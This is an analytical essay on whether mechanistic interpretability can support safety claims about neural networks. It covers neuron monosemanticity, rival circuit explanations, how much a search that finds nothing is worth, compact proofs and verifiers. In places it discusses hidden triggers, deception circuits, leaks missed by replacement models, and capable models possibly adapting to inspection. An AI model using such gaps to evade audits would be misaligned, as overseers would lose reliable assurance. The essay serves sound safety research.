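By 2023, most researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of a network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and cited one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this were a large part of the reason researchers built sparse autoencoders.

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover such neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the evidence. He now thinks the famous neuron detected a V shape that cats' faces and cars have in common (*Media Monitor*, 2026). In another well-known example, InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later part of the network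 uses that combination, so it wasn't a way of storing cars.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became less specific, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the neurons start to mix unrelated things, but they didn't.

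For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two "poles". In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many of the apparent exceptions seem to have functions that developed from one another. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

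Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This flexibility is a risk for assessors, because someone who looks hard enough can find a common theme in almost any list of texts. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences.

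In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they examined. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on their descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

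The last result is impressive because a description that only summarised old examples would probably not produce it. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judging model is wrong about 5 per cent of both the active and the inactive passages, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Tigges and colleagues also say some neurons really are polysemantic, and that their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active.

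They justify concentrating on strong activations by showing that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts to zero raised the model's average error by only 2.9 per cent. On the scaling assumed in the earlier GPT-4 example, though, that rise would be like training the model with only 56 per cent of the compute.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. In every family of ordinary, or "dense", models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, for instance, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

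| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Someone reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to cover the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. Hendrycks and Hiscott's third premise predicts this, even if every neuron is readable.

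inneratom-ai also found that mixture-of-experts models can make neurons look more selective than they are. The model sorts tokens before it sends them to the experts, so each neuron sees only a narrow range of text. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

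A particular task can depend on far fewer neurons. About 100 are enough to control whether a model matches its verbs to their subjects. Factual recall seems harder to explain. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain how a model with 2.8 billion weights gets from an athlete's name to the sport they play. They narrowed the search to five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, but couldn't explain how these neurons do it. They could still read the answer once the model had looked it up, and suggested that researchers might treat the look-up itself as a black box.

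*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, fits this picture. It looks mainly at what each neuron contributes to the output, and less at what activates it. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and the Jacobian lens can translate that vector into words. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

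This is the strongest evidence so far that neurons are sensible parts, because Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. It also shows the idea's limits. If a fact depends on many neurons, an assessor can't check just one neuron to find out whether a model has forgotten something dangerous. Studying neurons in the MLP layers also doesn't explain how attention selects the information that reaches them.

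Other researchers have reacted coolly to Cammarata's larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Any such percentage is hard to define, but Hilton is right that interpreting individual neurons falls far short of understanding a model. Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

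That question is close to the centre of the dispute, because a circuit is a combination of neurons. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still have no clear way to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins. In Simon's terms, they have found good candidates for the cubicles but don't know where the walls of the rooms are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems in situations nobody had tried. Descriptions based on existing text may not cover those situations.

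### Laws at a higher level

Scientists who study complex systems often look for regularities in the whole before explaining the parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend the same for AI. In representation engineering, the method they prefer, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They say researchers have already used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. DeepMind's finding that a simple probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders is some evidence for their approach, since a probe also uses a pattern across a whole layer without explaining where it comes from.

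*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) goes further and proposes looking for general laws of how networks learn and behave. One such law links training compute to average error. A more famous example, from physics, is that the pressure of a gas depends in a simple way on its temperature and volume, although nobody can track its individual molecules. A litre of air has about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so random differences between them change the pressure by less than one part in 100 billion.

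A law about averages is less useful for safety, where people often care about rare exceptions. Park quotes ecologists who say it may be possible to predict a forest's mix of species but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Similarly, a law could predict a model's average error very accurately but not which prompt will make it reveal a password.

High-level theories could still help with this by showing researchers where to look. Nobody would have tested the adding network for rotations without some idea of the mathematics involved. Studying details can also reveal larger structures, as when Gurnee and colleagues found the global workspace by reading individual states. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now studies models at several levels of abstraction.

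### Complete accounts and partial ones

The complex-systems argument is a fairly strong reason to doubt that people could read a complete account of a neural network. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, hundreds of thousands of them contribute to each token, components back one another up, and some facts are spread over so many neurons that researchers have not worked out how a model retrieves them. This doesn't prove that a shorter account is impossible, since the microprocessor also looked like a muddle to people who used the wrong methods. But the burden is on those who expect a shorter account to show how the parts combine, and so far they have mostly shown what single parts do.

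This argument is much weaker against partial accounts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Comparisons of neurons suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge had only hidden it. None of this required knowing how the models write a sonnet or do arithmetic.

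A partial account of a model can support a claim that the model will never do something only if the parts left out can't affect that behavior. For example, an assessor of the email assistant can ignore the neurons that handle grammar only if someone has shown that those neurons can't affect whether the assistant sends a password.

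## Can an explanation be shown to be correct and complete?

Most safety claims are claims of absence, including the claim that the grammar neurons can't affect whether the assistant sends a password. An assessor wants to know that nothing in a model makes it leak passwords or respond to a hidden trigger. But most interpretability findings are claims of presence, such as the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for words it plans to rhyme.

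Showing that a model contains a mechanism is easier than showing that it doesn't. Researchers can confirm that a mechanism exists by changing it and watching the output change, but no single experiment can confirm that one doesn't exist. The evidence for absence is a search that found nothing, and its strength depends on how much of the model the search covered and how reliably it would have found the mechanism there.

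### Where an explanation can fall short

Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports that it "found no deception circuit". Such a circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They also warn of three ways an explanation can be wrong or incomplete even about the computations that researchers did examine.

A model can reconstruct a network's activations accurately without reproducing the computation behind them. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and you can't tell from the list which one was used. A transcoder trained to match a layer's output might learn a different method from the layer's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder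 could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same results.

Such a difference can matter for safety. The email assistant from earlier computes G = max(0, A + P − 1), where A and P measure how strongly it recognises an outside recipient and a password. If the user hasn't approved the message, the assistant sends it when its score, 1 − 3G, is above zero. Suppose a replacement model computes G = A × P instead. The two formulas agree whenever A and P are each 0 or 1. But if both are 0.6, the original sends the password, while the replacement gets G = 0.36 and a score of −0.08, so it blocks the message. An assessor who studied only the replacement would miss the leak.

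Barez and colleagues therefore argue that a mechanism missing from a replacement model may still exist in the original. If researchers find a mechanism in the replacement, they can test it by intervening on the original, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for "rabbit". They can't do this for a mechanism that the replacement lacks, because they don't know what to change. They would need other assurance, such as a proven limit on how far the two models can differ.

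A circuit can also be sufficient for a behaviour on the test examples without being complete. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France", to the correct one.

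Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. In those cases, someone who stopped after finding one subset would have found a real cause of the change but missed another.

Finally, a label can sound plausible without describing what a part does. Yavuz found 12 neurons in another model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This made "stores knowledge about capitals" a plausible label, but replacing the first 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries barely changed the model's preference. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they could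 hardly determine which capital the model chose.

### Three explanations of the same networks

These mistakes can occur even in a network small enough to test on every input. Three teams studied the same kind of network and reached three different explanations.

Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group, and they have long studied this one. Given two shuffles, the network had to name the single shuffle with the same effect. It had one hidden layer of neurons and only 14,400 possible input pairs.

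Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the rotations in the network that learned to add. A rotation can be written as a matrix, and so can a shuffle. If M_a and M_b are the matrices for shuffles a and b, their product is the matrix for the combined shuffle. In this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

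tr(M_a M_b M_c⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The evidence looked strong. Scores calculated from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output, and keeping only that part of the output reduced the error by 70 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues also found entries of the matrices in the weights and the neurons. Removing the components they considered important destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

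Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found almost no sign that the network multiplied matrices. They thought its neurons checked where individual cards end up. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position k to position 5. Card 1 ends up in position 5 only if j = k. A neuron can check this by adding a number that depends on j to one that depends on k, so that the two numbers cancel when j = k. The network can identify the combined shuffle from many such checks. The sets of shuffles that these neurons distinguish are called cosets.

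Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers cut accuracy from almost 100 per cent to zero, and reversing both left it unchanged, as the account predicted. They also showed that the output would resemble the traces even if the network were only counting cosets, so much of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations. They wrote that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network.

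In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found both accounts incomplete. Each had identified a real property of single neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices. In the coset account, the two numbers cancel when the positions match, but the account did not specify how far the total is from zero when they don't. If the total were often close to zero in those cases, the network would make mistakes.

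In the new account, the network typically represents the five cards as five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and a shuffle rearranges them. At least one neuron handles each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Adding up the neurons' outputs gives each possible answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right one. The account also explains why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which the first paper had left unexplained. The common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

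Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network they knew the coset account could not describe. The results pointed in the same direction, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the account. They then calculated how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of 100 networks, while the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. They caution that failing to obtain a guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic.

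The new explanation also had gaps, as Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. In many of the others, they could identify how the network departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs.

This case is partly encouraging, because the third explanation kept what was right in the first two and showed how they fit together. But after either of the first two papers, an assessor would have had a detailed explanation, backed by successful interventions, that missed an important part of the mechanism. The researchers also had advantages that nobody has with a language model, including a complete list of inputs and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task.

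### When several explanations pass every test

Further work eventually produced a better account of those networks. In other cases, the usual tests may not be able to single out one explanation, a problem known as non-identifiability.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The trained network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit inside it.

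They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations, which were ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that fit the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly, with a total of 159 different matches between their steps and parts of the network.

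As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to learn more tasks at once, but only up to about four tasks. This offers some hope for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but nobody has shown that learning many tasks leaves only one explanation.

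Large models are also likely to have many circuits for the same behaviour, because they have so many subsets of components. A network with just 40 components has about a trillion subsets, and some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an argument of this kind to prove that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that, in practice, replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

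### Does it matter which explanation is right?

An assessor may not need to choose between competing explanations. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and engineers can use either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network might be acceptable if each is good enough for predicting or controlling it. For safety, it would be enough if all of them implied that the network never shows the dangerous behavior.

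Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests were able to detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

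Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement. Mahale asked whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study used GPT-2 small, an old language model, on a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale varied seven choices analysts must make, such as how to remove a component and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published code. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour came from and how many components it involved.

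Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent of analyses) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next (28 per cent) to the late layers. The circuits also tended to get different examples right, so they weren't just different descriptions of one mechanism.

Some of this disagreement comes from poor circuits. About a third of them had only ten of a possible 32,491 connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent. That is still too high for an official document. However, both studies cover narrow tasks in small models, so neither shows how often rival explanations of a larger model would agree.

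Mahale proposes that assessors accept a claim only if a large share of defensible analyses, such as 95 per cent, lead to it. This would expose claims that depend on an analyst's arbitrary choices, but not mistakes that all the analyses share. For example, if none of the test messages contains the secret phrase that makes an email assistant leak passwords, every analysis could lead to the conclusion that the assistant is safe.

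Another reply is that we can rank explanations by compression, meaning how briefly they account for what the network does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that compression is closely related to understanding, although a compressed computer file shows that the two aren't the same. They also want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output, which would rule out many rival explanations, including a transcoder that skips steps.

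Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity can settle the matter, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation for using one more neuron. A more serious problem for safety is that compression favours explanations of what a network usually does, while an assessor may care most about the exceptions. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the secret phrase, and one message in a million contains it. In a record of a million messages, an explanation that leaves out the phrase gets one message wrong, and identifying that message takes only about 20 bits. Leaving out the phrase therefore saves 80 bits. Including it would save space only in a record of at least about five million messages.

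### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Even an incomplete search should make an assessor somewhat more confident. In the earlier example of a clean scan, the chance of a hidden problem fell from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Suppose the chance that a dangerous mechanism exists is again 10 per cent, but researchers examine only 70 per cent of the model. They would notice the mechanism 90 per cent of the time if it were in that part, again with no false alarms. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, they have a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent chance of finding it if it exists, and a 37 per cent chance of missing it. After they find nothing, the probability that it exists is

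(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 per cent. The search has cut the risk by more than half. But to bring the probability down to one in a million, the researchers would need a search that misses such a mechanism less than about once in 110,000 times.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. The result depends on the chance that the mechanism would be in the part researchers examined, which can be much lower than that part's share of the model. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

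| Chance that the mechanism, if it exists, is in the examined part | Chance of finding it | Probability that it exists after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 63% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, the researchers have examined 70 per cent of the model and learned nothing about the danger.

Researchers have reason to expect dangerous mechanisms to be in the unexamined part of a model more often than chance would suggest. They understand common concepts better than rare ones, and their tools work worst on unusual text, such as the disguised request that Haiku refused. A mechanism that operates only in rare situations is therefore harder to find than one in constant use. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models could adapt to inspection. Nobody can yet measure what share of a language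 model researchers have examined, or how likely a particular danger is to be in that share.

A second search can help if it uses a different method. If it also had a 63 per cent chance of finding the mechanism, independently of the first, and both found nothing, the probability that the mechanism is present would fall to about 1.5 per cent. If both methods overlooked the same things, the probability would stay at about 4 per cent.

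Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a search covered. Researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, instead of saying that no such circuit exists. The narrower claim is more honest, but it may rule out little, because attribution scores measure how much each part contributes to the output on the prompts researchers tried. A mechanism that was inactive on all of those prompts would score zero.

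## Can understanding a network yield a proof about its behaviour?

One way to avoid overlooking a mechanism is to run the network on every possible input, which also proves how the network behaves. A very small network that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, told Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that checking them all takes about a minute. But each additional token multiplies the work by 64, so at that speed checking every eight-token sequence would take about 32 years. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs, too many for any computer to check.

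A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the network treats them alike. An explanation of the network's mechanism might supply that reason. Researchers call a proof shortened in this way a compact proof.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of small networks to prove facts about their behaviour. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP layer. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

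The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence "5, 20, 19, 3", the 20 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 19 gets nearly all the rest, so 20 gets the highest score.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They proved on paper that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and doesn't include the time people spend studying the network beforehand.

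The explanation determines which inputs can be checked together. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. So to prove that the network gets "5, 20, 19, 3" right, the program only has to check simpler sequences, such as "19, 20, 19, 3", that keep the 20 and the final 3 and fill the other places with 20s and copies of one other number. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. For sequences of 20 numbers, this replaces checking about 10³⁶ inputs with something like 100 million steps.

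Some proofs are even shorter because they rely on more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
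| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one adjustment | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also avoid multiplying out some of the matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

The adjustment that raises the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent shows how understanding a network helps. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is f + g, and both parts depend on the largest number in the sequence. When that number is small, f is 0 and g is 10. When it is large, f is 10 and g is 0. The lead is always 10, but a program that finds the lowest value of each part separately and adds them gets 0, as if the number were small and large at once. Someone who knows that g depends almost entirely on the largest number can add g's average in each case to f before the program looks for the minimum. The program then finds the correct lead of 10.

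In this method, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. This is an advantage over tests such as ablation, which a wrong explanation can pass.

The guarantee covers average accuracy, but safety often depends on rare failures. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent could be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. When Filan raised this problem, Gross replied that the same programs could give dangerous cases more weight, or count the inputs on which the network might fail, but that the bounds might be much worse.

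### How small errors ruin a bound

The shortest proofs give weak guarantees mainly because of parts of the network that seem to do nothing. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", makes up almost all of the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like random noise. Proofs that relied on the main pattern tended to give tighter bounds in networks where it was more dominant.

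A proof still has to show that the noise is harmless. The program could check this by multiplying out the matrices, but that takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. Instead, they bound the noise in each matrix separately and assume that it combines in the worst possible way.

We can estimate how much this worst-case bound overstates the error. Suppose every entry in the four noise matrices is randomly either a or −a, and each matrix shares a dimension of 32 with the next, as here. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ terms, each of size a⁴. Random signs mostly cancel, so the total is typically about √(32³) × a⁴. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the total is 32³ × a⁴, about 181 times as large. If the shared dimensions were 4,096, as in a larger language model, the worst case would be about 262,000 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues found that their worst-case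 bound exceeded the actual error by orders of magnitude, and that the resulting proof guaranteed nothing.

Multiplying out the matrices would take a manageable amount of computation even in a fairly large model. But most models have nonlinear steps between the matrices, and Gross told Filan that a proof would have to consider all the ways these steps might interact, which could take about as much work as running the model on every input.

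The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this research but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that an absence of structure is hard to prove. For example, we expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but that reasoning is not a proof. ARC therefore works on estimates that give up the certainty of proof.

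Gross was more hopeful in 2025, and said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. He suggested retraining networks to suppress the noise, or rearranging them so that things that work only on average work systematically. He said his project had begun as an attempt to get proofs and had become a way of measuring explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, since a tight bound is a sign that an explanation is accurate and a short proof that it is simple. Wu and colleagues used them to compare explanations of the networks that combined shuffles.

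### From one attention layer to a language model

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a method that could in principle work for any model. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of many layers at once, so a single list of active features describes what is happening throughout the model.

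The proof begins by working out how well the model would do if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It then limits how far the real activations can be from the description, one layer at a time:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error introduced at that layer. Suppose K is 2 and t is 0.1 at every layer, and the error starts at zero. The bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, and about 105,000 after twenty.

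Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. If each neuron responded to only one feature at a time, the proof could treat features separately, which would take far less work than treating every text separately. The researchers tested this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. When they trained the crosscoder to reduce this overlap, the share rose to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 per cent with a 20 per cent increase.

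This was not enough for a useful proof. The bounds are still informative only within a single MLP layer, not for the whole model. So far, the evidence favours ARC's view. Two years after the first compact proofs, researchers have automated more of the work but have no informative guarantee for even a small language model.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Specialists in software verification have tools that can check a network without an explanation of how it works. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of an unsafe output, and tries to establish whether any of those inputs leads to such an output. If it proves that none does, the guarantee covers every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many.

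The email assistant from earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Without the user's approval, it sends a message when s = 1 − 3G is above zero, where G = max(0, A + P − 1) and A and P stand for an outside recipient and a password. If A and P each lie between 0.9 and 1, then G lies between 0.8 and 1, so s lies between −2 and −1.4 and the assistant blocks every such message. If A and P can be as low as 0.6, s ranges from −2 to 0.4, and the guarantee fails. This failure reflects a real flaw in the assistant, the leak at 0.6 described earlier.

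A verifier can also fail to prove something true. Suppose two neurons both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range can show only that the result lies between −1 and 1. It makes the same mistake as the program that minimised f and g separately. Splitting the inputs into two halves narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splitting narrows it more. Verifiers can also track how neurons depend on one another.

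A verifier can in principle compute an exact answer for networks whose neurons turn negative totals into zero. It treats each neuron as either on or off, and for each combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula. But 100 neurons that could be either on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, so verifiers usually approximate.

For this reason, most of this research has proved claims about small neighbourhoods of inputs, such as that no slight change to a particular photograph of a stop sign will change how the network classifies it. This guarantee covers infinitely many images, but they are all nearly identical.

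### What a certified circuit guarantees

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to the explanations themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits in small image networks. The full network and the circuit receive the same image, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

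Their method can certify that this difference stays below a chosen limit for every image within a small distance of the original images. It can also certify that the difference on the original images stays below the limit when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have across a range of inputs. This second certificate addresses a weakness of ablation and patching, whose results can depend on which replacement values the researchers choose.

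On the first test, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood, depending on the dataset. All of the new method's circuits did, because the search removes a part only if the verifier confirms that the circuit stays faithful without it. These circuits were only slightly larger. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13. But each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second, even though the network is tiny by current standards.

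Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain useless parts even if removing any one part breaks it. Suppose three neurons hold the values y, x and x, each either 0 or 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x cancel, so the output is always y. Removing one copy makes the output wrong when x is 1, but removing both never changes it. An assessor who wants to trace each part to a purpose would therefore need a stronger test than removing parts one at a time. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their search leaves no group of parts that could be removed without breaking the circuit.

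*Certified Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a different kind of guarantee, which concerns how sensitive a circuit is to the choice of examples. The method runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples. In the standard setting for images, each example has a 60 per cent chance of being left out of any given run. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it can be inferred with confidence that more than 95 per cent of such runs would include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95 per cent would exclude it. It leaves the remaining components out of the circuit without certifying them either way.

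With 99.9 per cent confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the required level of agreement and p is the probability of leaving out an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. The largest value of r that the researchers report is 59. Reaching 59 at the same level of agreement would require leaving out about 99 per cent of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large collection.

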